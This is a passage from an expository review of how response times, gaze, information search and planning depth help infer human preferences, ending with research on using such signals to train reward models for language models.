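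That cause may still be a computational limit. In the most common cycles, people repeatedly accepted slightly less money for a slightly better chance of winning, but then accepted a much lower chance for a much larger prize, which took them back to the first gamble. They may value small and large changes differently, or they may overlook small differences in the prize, which would lead to the same choices, perhaps just as fast. Theorem 1 can't separate these explanations, because it assumes that errors average to zero. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use "preference" for whatever is stable in a person's choices, so a systematic error counts as one.

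*Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, a second paper by Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, applies the same method to two well-known anomalies. The first is the *common ratio effect*. Many people prefer 16 Swiss francs for certain to an 80 per cent chance of 21, but when both chances are divided by four, they prefer a 20 per cent chance of 21 to a 25 per cent chance of 16. This contradicts expected utility theory, in which people weight the utility of each prize by its probability, so dividing both probabilities by the same number should not change which option is better.

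The *common consequence effect* is similar. Someone may prefer 17 francs for certain to a gamble with a 15 per cent chance of 23 francs and an 80 per cent chance of 17. Taking an 80 per cent chance of 17 francs away from both options leaves a choice between a 20 per cent chance of 17 and a 15 per cent chance of 23, and many people then prefer the chance of 23.

McGranaghan and colleagues argued in 2024 that noise could explain the evidence for the common ratio effect. Suppose someone follows expected utility theory, and the certain 16 francs has a utility advantage of 1.2 over the gamble. Dividing the probabilities by four reduces this advantage to 0.3. With the usual formula for noisy choice, the person takes the safer option 77 per cent of the time in the first pair and 57 per cent in the second. If they face each pair once, they have a 33 per cent chance of switching from safe to risky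 and a 13 per cent chance of switching from risky to safe. An experimenter who tested many such people would find a common ratio effect even though they all follow expected utility theory.

Repeated choices expose this error, because the person still chooses the safer option more than half the time in both pairs. Asymmetric noise could also reverse which option the person chooses most often, so response times may help. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had 115 students choose 11 times between the options in each of 18 pairs. The condition of Theorem 1 revealed a preference in almost 90 per cent of cases. Both effects appeared often in these revealed preferences, and the researchers conclude that noise cannot explain the effects.

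Response times contribute to this conclusion only when a student's answers vary. If a student chooses the same option all 11 times, that option is ahead at every deadline however long the choices take, so the condition holds automatically. Such a record is good but not conclusive evidence of a preference, because someone who chooses an option 80 per cent of the time has about a 9 per cent chance of choosing it 11 times in a row.

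Two earlier results make choices of the certain option harder to interpret. Theorem 1 requires the same relation between strength of preference and speed for both options. Benkert and colleagues say this is more plausible when the options have few observable differences, but a certain payment is visibly simpler than a gamble. If people choose it faster for this reason, or have a head start toward it like the one Lopez-Persem and colleagues found, applying the theorem can indicate a preference for certainty that doesn't exist. Zilker and Pachur also simulated people whose only bias was to look more at the safe option, and these simulated people seemed to overweight certainty. Such an attention error would be systematic, so it could produce the common ratio effect and pass the test.

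### Which conclusions needed an intervention?

The cases differ in how much of the argument the process data carry.

| Case | Conclusion drawn | Process data used | Added intervention | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | High offers come mostly from failing to look ahead | Boxes opened | Computer opponents and training | Training also suggested what to offer |
| Generosity | Some generous choices are mistakes | Response times, brain scans | Random reversal of outcomes | Motives that the model leaves out |
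| Generosity in a hurry | Some selfish choices come from not considering the partner | Gaze | Forced gaze | Early gaze partly reflects preferences |
| Food | Some unhealthy choices come from considering health late | Mouse movements | None in the original study | A low weight on health |
| Defaults | People lean toward a favourite category before weighing the items | Response times, gaze | None | The lean may be sensible |
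| Cycles and certainty | Some inconsistent choices are not noise | Response times | None | Systematic error |

In bargaining, most of the evidence came from the interventions, which were computer opponents and training. The average offers of $2.11, $1.84 and $1.22 would support nearly the same conclusion without the look-ups. The look-ups made the conclusion more specific by showing that untrained players had not gathered the information they needed and that training changed how they gathered it. Without the computer opponents, the same look-ups would have been consistent with a simple preference for equal splits.

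Forcing people's gaze was informative for a similar reason. It changed their attention but not the payments, so a change in generosity was evidence that attention mattered. The random reversals in Hutcherson and colleagues' experiment were less informative, because they came after the choice and the researchers had to infer from brain activity how the men felt about them. A more direct test would have shown each man some of his generous and selfish choices again, with plenty of time, and let him change them. If about half of the generous choices were mistakes, he should reverse many more of those than of the selfish ones.

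Process data came closest to being sufficient when the rival explanation was noise or a head start, because both predict specific patterns in response times. Lopez-Persem and colleagues could compare a head start with a difference in drift because the two affect slow choices differently. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues could rule out whole families of noise without choosing a particular one. Neither result shows whether people were choosing well.

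An experimenter could show people the choices that form a cycle side by side and ask whether they want to change any. Someone who had overlooked small differences in the prizes would have a reason to revise. Keeping the cycle after seeing all its consequences would be better evidence of a preference than choosing fast. The experimenter would still have to judge which choice to trust, since people may also revise to appear consistent, just as the trained bargainers may have offered $1.25 because they thought it was the expected answer.

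## Can thinking time and information search show how far ahead someone planned?

The bargainers who offered too much had mostly failed to look ahead. The drift-diffusion model (DDM) has no parameter for how far ahead someone looks, because it describes a single choice between two options. In a maze or a board game, each action determines what the person can do next, so people also have to decide how many steps ahead to search. Someone who searches only a few steps ahead can look as if they prefer quick rewards.

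Suppose a person at a fork can turn left to a prize of 3 one step away, or right to a prize of 5 three steps away, and turns left. They may search only two steps ahead and never find the larger prize, or they may see both prizes and be impatient. If each step of waiting takes 30 per cent off a prize's value, the near prize is worth 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 and the far one 5 × 0.7³ = 1.7. Raising the far prize to 10 makes it worth 3.4, so an impatient person would turn right, but someone who searches only two steps ahead would still turn left. An observer can therefore sometimes distinguish limited search from impatience using actions alone, but needs to see choices in suitable mazes and have a good model of how the person searches.

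### Inferring a search budget from actions

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, jointly estimate what people want and how much they compute. In their opening example, an agent in a maze walks to a blue star when nothing else is available and to an orange star when it can easily find both. When the route to the orange star is harder to find but not longer, the agent settles for the blue one. A limited search explains all three walks, but no set of rewards does if the agent always finds the best route. The usual noise rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(αU), doesn't explain them either, because it depends on how good an action is and not on how hard that is to work out.

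In their model, a *budget* β is the number of steps for which a person runs a search procedure before acting. The person draws a new budget for each decision, and the observer never sees it. The probability of an action is therefore an average over budgets:

P(action) = Σ P(β) × P(action | situation, rewards, β).

Suppose that, under the model, the probability of turning left at the fork is 0.9 with a budget of 1 or 2, and 0.2 with a budget of 3. If the person has a budget of 3 a fifth of the time, the overall probability of turning left is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The observer looks for the rewards and the distribution of budgets that together make all the recorded actions most probable. To keep the calculation manageable, Jacob and colleagues use *anytime algorithms*, which can stop at any point and still return an answer. A search to depth 20 passes through every shallower depth,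 so one run gives predictions for all 20 budgets.

The first test of the method used simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each with its own reward. Each agent had a budget of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps. It searched that far ahead, judged the positions it reached by a rough rule based on the exits' distances and rewards, and then chose with some randomness. The method recovered the budgets almost perfectly. It also predicted 44 per cent of moves in new situations, compared with 20 per cent for the usual noise model, whose estimates did not distinguish agents that searched a few steps ahead from those that searched many.

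The rewards were apparently harder to recover. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining prediction errors entirely to errors in the inferred rewards, though the agents acted partly at random, which must also have caused some of them. If the explanation is even partly right, the method measured the agents' planning limit better than their preferences. The conditions were also ideal, because the fitted model used the same search procedure and the same rough rule as the agents. With real people, the observer has to guess both. Someone with a better sense of direction than the rule assumes would seem to search further ahead than they do.

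Jacob and colleagues then applied the method to records of a game in which a speaker describes one of three coloured patches and a listener tries to pick it out. A speaker may call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is more purple. The budget here is the number of steps of reasoning about how the other player will understand the words. From 46,994 rounds of play, the researchers inferred that the least successful pairs used words literally and that better pairs sometimes reasoned about each other.

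These budgets look sensible, but they barely helped the model identify what the speaker meant. With budgets estimated by skill, the model chose the intended patch 84.0 per cent of the time, compared with 83.9 per cent for a noise model and 83.3 per cent for a model without such reasoning. With budgets estimated by the difficulty of the round, its accuracy was 82.7 per cent, slightly worse than both alternatives. Even a literal listener can see all three patches, so there was little room for improvement.

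Allowing for limited search matters more when a plan fails. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed people videos of a character moving through a maze to collect one of three gems, some behind locked doors. Each key opens one door. In one video, the character uses its only key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem, leaves the other keys behind and gets stuck. As soon as it opened the first door, viewers concluded that it wanted the red gem, although they could see that it would never get there. The usual noise model assigned a higher probability to the yellow gem after the door was opened, because that was the only gem the character could still reach without a key.

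The viewers were right, because Alanqary and colleagues had designed the path as a failed attempt to reach the red gem. In their model, the character plans as far ahead as a randomly drawn search budget allows, carries out the partial plan and then plans again. Across 16 videos, the model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with the average judgements of 18 people, higher than for any rival model. Two rivals, which allowed only for random slips in single actions, did slightly better on videos in which the character just took a few stray steps, so a limited search budget is not the best explanation of every mistake.

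### What a pause adds

A person's actions are often consistent with several goals, especially early on. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2023), in *Goal Recognition with Timing Information*, use thinking time to infer which goal the person is pursuing. In their example, a friend's move in a board game fits both an easy goal with a low reward and a difficult goal with a high reward. A quick move suggests that the friend is pursuing the easy goal, while a long pause before the move suggests the difficult one.

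To make this precise, they simulate how long a player would think in the current position when pursuing each possible goal. The simulated planner builds a tree of possible action sequences, adding one set of positions at a time and updating its estimates of the cost of reaching the goal. After n rounds of this, it stops with probability

n / (n + 10,000 · I · e^(−n/I)), where I = c₁ / (1.2c₂ − c₁).

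Here c₁ is the estimated cost of reaching the goal if the player starts with the best available action, and c₂ is the estimated cost if they start with the second-best. Zhang and colleagues chose the constants by hand to produce plausible times. Provided the estimates stay the same during the search, costs of 10 and 14 give an I of 1.47, and the search typically ends after about 10 rounds. If both costs are 10, I is 5 and the search typically takes about 29 rounds. As in the DDM, decisions take longer when the alternatives are close, but here the alternatives are two ways of pursuing a goal, so the expected time depends on which goal the player has.

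The observer then scores each goal by how well it explains the record. The likelihood has an action part and a timing part:

P(record | goal) = Π P(action | goal, position) × Π P(time | goal, position).

This split assumes that, given the goal and the position, thinking time is independent of the action chosen and of earlier thinking. In the action part, a move that adds one unit to the cost of reaching the goal makes that goal less likely by a factor of e (about 2.7). In the timing part, the likelihood is proportional to e^(−|t − t*|), where t is the observed time and t* is the simulated time converted to the same scale.

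One of their examples comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes to marked squares. The worker can now put a box on square A with a single push, but to get it to square B, the worker would have to push it away and then back. The route so far is equally good for both, so the actions don't reveal the goal. Suppose the simulated planner would think for 1 second if the goal were A and for 4 seconds if it were B, and the worker pauses for 3.5 seconds. The timing parts are then e^(−2.5) = 0.08 for A and e^(−0.5) = 0.61 for B, so the pause favours B by about 7 to 1. A pause can also reverse the conclusion drawn from the route. If a walker's route fits B better than A, but the walker stops to think where the way to B is obvious, A may be the real goal.

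In practice, Zhang and colleagues either put the two parts on a common scale and add them, or use time only to break ties between goals that explain the actions equally well, rather than simply multiplying the parts. They compared these methods on ten standard planning problems, using the first quarter of each action sequence. The standard data contain no thinking times, so they generated times with their own planner. One observer model ran the same planner to predict the times. A mismatched model used I itself as the predicted time, without running the search. The scores below are based on the average rank of the true goal. Lower is better, and random guessing scores 10.

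| Observer's model of thinking time | Time added to the action evidence | Time used only to break ties |
|---|---|---|
| None (actions only) | 6.22 | 6.22 |
| Same planner as the actor | 3.82 | 4.43 |
| Mismatched | 7.10 | 6.16 |

These scores use an existing method for the action part. With the version that Zhang and colleagues developed, adding time improved the score from 6.06 to 3.76 with the right planner but worsened it to 7.48 with the mismatched one. The mismatch was fairly mild, since the true stopping rule includes I, yet an observer with the wrong model of thinking time still did worse than one who ignored time. Using time only to break ties reduces this harm but also loses some of the benefit.

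Time helped most when the observer had seen few actions. In a block-stacking problem, it improved the average rank of the true goal from 2.53 to 1.67 after a quarter of the actions, but only from 1.03 to 1.00 after all of them. (Another table in the paper gives different ranks for the first quarter, but time helps in both.)

The method is bound to do better when the observer knows exactly how the actor plans, so Zhang and colleagues also collected thinking times from 50 people solving 24 Sokoban puzzles, made from six maps with four possible goals each. The first move was always forced and gave no information about the goal, so an observer who used only actions could rank the true goal no better than 2.5 out of 4 on average. Adding the time before the first move improved this to 1.75. Within each map, ranking the goals by the simulated planner's thinking time gave almost the same order as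 ranking them by people's, and no goal was off by more than one rank.

This is good evidence that thinking time carries information about goals. But the analysis has one data point per puzzle, so it apparently pools the times of many people, and a single person's thinking time would be a much noisier signal. Some of the harder goals were also impossible to reach, and people may have spent part of the time discovering this. People seldom attempt impossible goals outside an experiment.

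The method assumes a person's computational limits to infer their goal. If someone thinks slowly about everything, an observer who has no baseline for them will tend to infer a harder goal. Someone who plans the whole route before moving will pause once and then act quickly, but the method treats each pause as the full effort behind the next action. A quick move may also come from habit, or from giving up on a hard problem, as in Gonçalves's model. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants seemed to plan a complete path while others considered only the next few steps, and they suggest estimating these differences for each person.

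### Making people open each piece of information

A pause shows that someone may be thinking, but not what they are thinking about. *Mouselab-MDP* is a computer task that makes people request each piece of information they use to plan. It applies the older method of hiding information behind boxes to sequences of moves. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a series of decisions in which each action affects both the immediate reward and the next situation.) *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* (Jain, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which a spider takes one of six possible three-step paths through a web, collecting a gain or loss at each location. A player can pay $1 of game money to click on any location and see its value, but only before the spider moves.

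At the first step, the possible values are −4, −2, 2 and 4, all equally likely. At the second they are twice as large, and at the last they are −48, −24, 24 and 48. A player who opens nothing earns zero on average. Opening one of the final locations reveals a gain of 24 or 48 half the time, and otherwise the player can take another path, so opening it is worth (24 + 48)/4 = 18 on average, before the fee. Opening a first-step location is worth only (2 + 4)/4 = 1.5. A player who wants money should therefore open a final location first.

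The order of clicks can show why someone plans badly. One participant in Jain and colleagues' study began by opening two first-step locations, and by the last round was opening three final-step locations. The rewards were of the same kind throughout, so an unsuitable strategy explains the early clicks better than a preference for small, early gains does. To track such changes, Jain and colleagues built a statistical method that estimates which of 79 strategies a person used in each round. They acknowledge that clicks are only indirect evidence of thought, and that having to click may change how people plan.

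The psychologist Falk Lieder's research group has used the same task to estimate how burdensome people find planning. Felso, Jain and Lieder (2020), who introduced the approach, suggest that people may neglect long-term consequences because looking further ahead takes more effort, which would make some apparent impatience a computational limit. Researchers normally use inverse reinforcement learning to infer which outcomes a person values. In this task the experimenter sets those values, so researchers can instead infer how burdensome the person finds thinking.

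*Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People's Subjective Planning Costs* (Felso, 2024) extends the method with a model in which people weigh the benefit of each click against its cost, with some randomness. The model includes costs for effort in general, for each step further into the future, for moving the mouse, and for departing from a forward or a backward order of search. Suppose each step into the future costs a player the equivalent of $6. Opening a final location then costs 3 × $6 + $1 = $19, more than the $18 the look is worth. This player opens nothing and picks a path blindly, despite wanting money as much as anyone else.

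Felso expects people with a high depth cost to favour nearer locations. But with these rewards, a depth cost high enough to stop someone looking at the final step would also stop them looking at the first, which is worth only $1.50. So the model also needs random clicking or another cost to explain why someone would open only the nearest locations.

In a validation experiment with 335 people, Felso made looking ahead slower by adding a delay after each click. In one condition, people had to wait 7 seconds after opening a first-step location and 17 seconds after opening a final one. When there were delays, the share of clicks that went to final locations fell from 75 to 57 per cent, and the average estimated depth cost rose from 1.07 to 1.61. Felso reports that the method reliably recovered differences in this cost for around 70 per cent of people. The general cost of effort was harder to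 study. People clicked less when every click brought a delay, but lengthening that delay did not reduce clicks any further.

The method can therefore detect a cost of looking ahead that an experimenter has imposed, but it can't show why someone who faces no delay is reluctant to look ahead. They may find it difficult, dislike it, or have something better to do with their time, and only the first is clearly a limit on ability. The estimates also seem to depend on the task. The average cost of departing from a backward search was 4.3 when the largest rewards were at the end, and 1.2 in another data set where they were at the start. If this cost were a stable trait, moving the rewards should not change it, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

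It is also uncertain which costs a person has. The version with all five costs fitted the group best, but simpler versions described most individuals better. When Felso simulated data from different versions, it was often impossible to tell which one had produced them. The estimated costs also did not predict people's answers to questionnaires about how much they plan, though either the questionnaires or the estimates could be at fault.

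The most important objection is that some people may look ahead less because they value later or riskier rewards less, as the impatient person at the fork does. Felso tested this by adding a discount rate and risk aversion to the model. The larger model fitted the clicks better, but simulated people with the fitted values did not behave like the real participants, so the question remains open. Impatience seems an unlikely explanation in this task, since the spider's three steps take seconds and the bonus depends on the total, but risk aversion is harder to rule out.

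Unopened boxes are easier to interpret in the web than in the bargaining experiment, because every location on the chosen path affects the player's pay. In the bargaining experiment, someone who only wanted an equal split had no need to look at later rounds. An unopened location in the web still does not prove that the player failed to look ahead, because looking may not be worth the fee. For example, a player who has seen a final reward of 48 has little reason to open anything else.

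### Depth of search in board games

Chess has many more possible sequences than the spider's web, and observers can usually assume that both players want to win. Jacob and colleagues assumed this when they applied their method to human games, so they estimated only the players' budgets. They modelled a player as examining a certain number of positions by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which repeatedly explores promising lines of play and updates its estimate of each move. They used about 6 million moves to learn how people judge positions, then about 75,000 more to estimate budgets.

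The estimated budgets were larger for stronger players, for players facing stronger opponents, and in games with more time. The last result comes closest to checking the method, because the rules of the game determine how much time players have. With budgets estimated separately for each skill level, the model predicted 44.2 per cent of moves, against 43.8 per cent for a rival model that varied how much players relied on search rather than habit, and 42.1 per cent for a model without search. The gain in accuracy is small, so other accounts of the same moves remain plausible. One is that stronger players judge positions better but search no further. Jacob and colleagues used the same way of judging positions for every player, so such players would seem to have larger budgets.

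*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden et al., 2023) studied a simpler game in which players had to get four pieces in a row. The researchers fitted a search model to the players' moves and found that estimated search depth rose with expertise. They also used the model to predict response times and eye movements. This is a useful check because two models that predict the same moves may predict different response times or eye movements.

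Thinking time doesn't directly measure how far ahead someone planned, because one player may examine more positions in a minute than another. Thinking time also depends on how much there is to gain from thinking. Russek and colleagues, in *Time spent thinking in online chess reflects the value of computation*, found that players spent longer on positions where planning was more beneficial, and that this tendency was stronger in better players. A long pause in chess may therefore mean that the player has recognised a position that rewards calculation. Someone who moves quickly in such a position may have already solved it or not noticed that it needed thought.

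Depth of search is also only one part of planning. Anand could certainly calculate far enough ahead to see the consequences of the capture he missed against Carlsen, but he was concentrating on his own plan. A single number for search depth can't describe a player who looks many moves ahead along one line and ignores another, but a record of where the player looked or which moves they considered might.

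### How people interpret one another's hesitation

People also draw conclusions from other people's pauses. Zhang and colleagues showed their 50 participants pairs of Sokoban videos that differed only in the pause before the last move, which lasted either half a second or 3 seconds. Viewers were less likely to choose the easier goal after the longer pause. But they still chose it more often than the harder one, while the algorithm switched to the harder one. The simulated planner would hardly ever think for 3 seconds about an easy goal, but people apparently found such a pause less surprising.

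In these puzzles, viewers took a pause as a sign that the player wanted something difficult, but in a choice between two items, a pause more often suggests that the person hardly cares which one they get. Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021) studied this second inference in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*. They compared people's judgements with those of an ideal observer who assumes that others choose as the DDM describes and infers the likely difference in utility from a choice and its timing.

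In the first experiment, 415 people watched videos of someone choosing between items in two bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. Viewers rated the strength of that person's preference from 0 (none) to 50 (strong), and their ratings fell by about 2.9 points for each extra second the choice took. The ratings matched the ideal observer's judgements well, although about a tenth of viewers ignored time and always reported the strongest possible preference.

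Viewers could also use time to predict a choice they had not seen. If someone chose A over B in 3 seconds and A over C in 9, then C is probably closer to A in value, so the person should prefer C to B. On a scale where 50 meant that both were equally likely, 478 viewers put the chance of C at 58 on average. When the person had instead chosen B over A quickly and C over A slowly, viewers put the chance of B at about 65. When the earlier choices alone were enough to show the preference, the averages were between 72 and 75. Like the ideal observer, viewers treated timing as weaker evidence than a choice.

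Gates and colleagues then described the person in the video as either careful or careless. In the DDM, a careless person has a low boundary and chooses quickly even without a strong preference, so observers should treat that person's speed as weaker evidence of a strong preference. Viewers attributed stronger preferences to careful people and to people who chose quickly. But the predicted larger effect of speed for careful people was statistically significant in only one of three versions of the experiment, and it was small in that version.

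In the first version, some viewers may not have believed that the person was careless, because the person in the video always looked focused. Almost half of the viewers did not consistently describe the supposedly careless person as careless. When Gates and colleagues replaced the videos with short written stories, nearly four-fifths of readers did, but speed still affected judgments about equally for careful and careless people. People seem to adjust their overall judgments for carelessness without realising that it makes speed less informative.

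None of these experiments shows whether the judgements were correct. The choices were staged, so there was no real preference to discover, and the ideal observer is only as good as the DDM. Gates and colleagues cite better evidence from games with real stakes. In one, each player received a private clue and saw what others had chosen. Players who also saw how long the others had taken were more likely to trust their own clue when the others were wrong. In another, bargainers earned more by using their opponents' response times.

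People can therefore benefit from interpreting hesitation, at least in simple games. The bowls in Gates and colleagues' videos were labelled only with letters, so viewers could not judge how hard the items were to compare. A friend who takes nine seconds to choose between two pension plans may care a great deal about the difference but find the plans hard to compare. It remains to be tested whether observers who can see both plans would allow for their complexity.

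## Do response times and gaze help AI systems learn what people value?

Developers of language models ask labelers to read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, a choice much like those in Gates and colleagues' videos. Developers usually keep only the choice, so a guess counts as much as a firm judgment. Several research groups have tried adding response times, gaze or mouse movements. These data might reduce the number of labels needed, account for differences between labelers, or separate what labelers want from how well they judge.

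### Fitting a reward model

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a developer trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a learned model of human preferences replaces a reward function supplied by the environment. This *reward model* gives each response a number, its reward. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how developers fit the reward model to pairs of responses. They use the e^(αU) rule for noisy choice, with the reward as U and α = 1. When there are two options, economists and statisticians call this rule the *Bradley–Terry model*. Training adjusts the rewards to minimise the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the rule gives to the labeler's actual choice. For example, if response A's reward is 1 higher than response B's, p is 0.73 when the labeler picks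 A and 0.27 when the labeler picks B, so −ln(p) is 0.31 in the first case and 1.31 in the second.

The drift-diffusion model (DDM) gives the same choice probabilities as the Bradley–Terry model when the difference between the two rewards equals 2bv. The Bradley–Terry model is therefore a DDM that ignores response times, and its rewards mix strength of preference (v) with caution (b).

### Learning from fewer comparisons

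*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* uses response times in a system that chooses which questions to ask. The system has a fixed amount of a person's time to find the option that person likes best. It describes each option by a list of features and assumes that utility is a weighted sum of them. For each pair it asks about, it divides the mean signed choice by the mean decision time, the ratio that Echenique and colleagues also use, and then estimates the weights by linear regression. After each round, it drops the options with the lowest estimated utility.

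Response times help most when preferences are strong. With a boundary of 1, a person chooses the better option 98.2 per cent of the time at a drift rate of 2 and 99.8 per cent at a drift rate of 3. Twenty choices would seldom be enough to distinguish the two rates, but the mean decision time falls from 0.48 to 0.33 seconds. A system that learns only from choices can look for pairs of options that are closer in value, but it can't identify those pairs in advance, and people take longer to choose between them.

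The researchers tested the method on three existing data sets of human choices and response times. They fitted a DDM to each participant and then used it to simulate that person's answers to new questions. Using response times led to fewer wrong recommendations in all three data sets, even when the system ignored non-decision time. But the simulated people followed the DDM exactly, so the test shows how much response times help when the model is correct, not how much they would help with real people.

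In RLHF, labelers usually see each pair only once, so a developer can't calculate a mean time for it and has to predict one from the content of the pair. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a training loss that tolerates errors in this prediction. With the boundary set to 1, their loss is the average of

(Y − (T − t)r₀ − rt)²,

where Y is the signed choice, T the recorded decision time, t the predicted mean time, r₀ a rough first estimate of the reward difference, and r the final estimate.

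Suppose the true difference is 0.5, so the mean signed choice is 0.46 and the mean time is 0.92 seconds. If the developer wrongly predicts a mean time of 1.2 seconds, dividing the mean choice by the predicted time gives an estimate of 0.39. If the first estimate, from choices alone, was 0.45, the new loss gives 0.49. The error in this new estimate is proportional to the error in the predicted time multiplied by the error in the first estimate, so it is small when both are moderately accurate. Sawarni and colleagues also prove that, as true reward differences grow, the error of a linear reward model fitted to choices grows exponentially, while their model's error grows only polynomially.

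Sawarni and colleagues ran their largest test on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 examples for comparing AI-generated images. The new loss produced more accurate rewards than either choices alone or the simpler way of using response times. However, they took an existing model's scores as the true rewards and simulated both the choices and the times. They also assumed that everyone shares one reward function. If people behave as the DDM predicts, the new loss reduces the number of labels needed.

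*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) makes the weaker assumption that a labeler's faster answers tend to reflect stronger preferences than the same labeler's slower ones. It groups comparisons, for example by labeler, and ranks each group from fastest to slowest. The reward model then learns to give larger reward differences to comparisons higher in the ranking. An extra item with a fixed score of 0 goes at the bottom of each ranking, which pushes the model to give the chosen response the higher reward.

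For two comparisons with predicted differences s₁ and s₂, where the first was faster, the probability of the observed ranking is

[e^s₁/(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1)] × [e^s₂/(e^s₂ + 1)].

If the model predicts a difference of 2 for the fast comparison and 1 for the slow one, the probability is 0.49. If it predicts the reverse, the probability is 0.22, so training favours the first prediction. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry rule.

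With simulated times, the method needed 61 to 83 per cent as much data to match the Bradley–Terry model, even when some simulated annotators were slower than others. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested the method on recorded times from MultiPref, a set of text comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, grouping the comparisons by annotator and text length. The resulting reward model did poorly, and they conclude that time was not a useful measure of preference strength in these data. They suggest that the annotation procedure caused this, because workers also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge separate qualities and justify their answers.

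Agreement among the four annotators of each pair worked better. Ranking comparisons by agreement raised the score on a separate test of reward models by 3.0 points, and matched the Bradley–Terry score with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. But agreement measures how many people share a preference, not how much each of them cares, so a slight preference that everyone shares would look strong.

The experiment also shows why such methods need a control with scrambled data. On MultiPref's own test set, even random rankings did better than standard Bradley–Terry training. Some of the improvement from a time-based method may therefore come from how it trains the model rather than from the response times.

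### When labelers want different things

Developers usually pool the choices of many anonymous labelers. Suppose 70 per cent of labelers slightly prefer response x, with a drift rate of 0.5 towards x, and 30 per cent strongly prefer response y, with a drift rate of 2 towards y. If everyone has a boundary of 1, labelers choose x about 52 per cent of the time, and a reward model fitted to the choices ranks x slightly higher. But the average drift rate towards x is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.25, which favours y.

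Dividing the mean choice by the mean time doesn't solve this. The mean signed choice is 0.034 and the mean time is 0.79 seconds, so the ratio is +0.04. The ratio works for one person, or for people with the same preference, but not for a group of people whose preferences differ.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how to recover the average drift rate across people. They multiply each signed choice by a weight that depends on its decision time, then average the results. They derive the weight so that, for a person with any drift rate v, the weighted choices average exactly v. The method therefore also works for a mixture of people, even if each of them answers only once. With a boundary of 1, their formula gives an answer a weight of 4.0 after 0.2 seconds, 1.0 after 0.5 seconds, 0.16 after one second, and nearly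 zero by two seconds.

The formula requires the boundary b, which can be estimated from the fastest answers. The method averages e^(−λt) over all the decision times t for a large number λ, so slow answers count for almost nothing. As λ grows, the average shrinks roughly like e^(−b√(2λ)) whatever the labelers' preferences, so b can be calculated from the rate at which it shrinks. Comparing the averages at two values of λ reduces the remaining bias.

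In simulations, the error of the Bradley–Terry estimate stopped falling as data accumulated, while the error of the new estimate kept shrinking. Echenique and colleagues then used the recorded response times in the Amasino data on delayed payments. They sampled up to 5,000 choices by 98 people, hid who had made each one, and tried to recover the average weights on money and delay. The cosine of the angle between the estimated and actual average weights was about 0.998 with response times and 0.993 to 0.994 without them, which corresponds to angles of about 4 degrees and 6 to 7 degrees.

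The improvement is real but small, and it was measured against the average of estimates from each person's choices. Each estimate is the person's preference multiplied by their boundary, so cautious people, who have higher boundaries, counted for more in the average. The test therefore could not show whether response times had separated preference from caution.

Echenique and colleagues regard the average drift rate as a utilitarian goal because it reflects how strongly people feel. This interpretation requires a given drift rate to reflect the same strength of preference in everyone. But drift also depends on processing efficiency, as the example of D and E showed, so a labeler who finds the responses easy to compare would count for more in the average than one who cares equally but finds them hard to compare.

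The method also assumes that everyone has the same boundary, and its estimates can be badly wrong if they don't. Suppose all labelers have a drift rate of 0.5, but half are careful, with a boundary of 1, and half are hurried, with a boundary of 0.5. The fastest answers come mostly from the hurried group, so with enough data the estimated boundary approaches 0.5. The formula then correctly estimates the hurried labelers' strength as 0.5, but estimates the careful labelers' as only about 0.06. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary and discuss possible adjustments.

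Another approach is to adapt to each new person. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict a person's next choice from a few past ones without retraining. They prove that a simplified, one-layer version can't adapt correctly to every new person from choices alone. It multiplies each choice by the difference in features between the options, averages the results, and applies a fixed linear rule to the average. That average is a nonlinear function of the person's preferences, and no linear rule can correct for this for everyone. Replacing each choice with the ratio of mean choice to mean response time makes the function linear.

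Sun and colleagues describe adaptation from binary choices as fundamentally impossible, but their proof covers only this simplified network. If the boundary is known, ordinary logistic regression can recover a person's preferences from enough choices. The theory for their method also requires several people with identical preferences to answer the same questions, so that the method can average their choices and response times.

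Their experiments with a larger model, GPT-2, still suggest a practical benefit. Adding simulated response times raised accuracy for a new kind of person from 69 to 88 per cent, but slightly lowered it for familiar kinds, from 93 to 91 per cent. Adding recorded times from 42 people choosing between gambles on food raised accuracy for new people from 63.1 to 70.5 per cent when the model saw 16 earlier choices, and from 58.1 to 60.5 per cent when it saw four. This is the clearest gain from recorded times among these studies, though the choices were about snacks and the model also had each person's ratings of the foods. Sun and colleagues warn that reliable times may be hard to collect.

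### Gaze and mouse movements

Some research on reward models uses predicted gaze instead of recorded gaze. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) used existing models to predict how long a typical reader would look at each word of a response, then gave a reward model both the text and these predictions. With Llama 3 8B as the base model, accuracy rose from 65.5 to 71.5 per cent on one data set and from 53.3 to 62.4 per cent on another. The predicted gaze depends only on the text, so these gains can't come from information about the labelers. Predicted gaze may help the reward model identify which words matter, but it can't show that a particular labeler skipped a paragraph.

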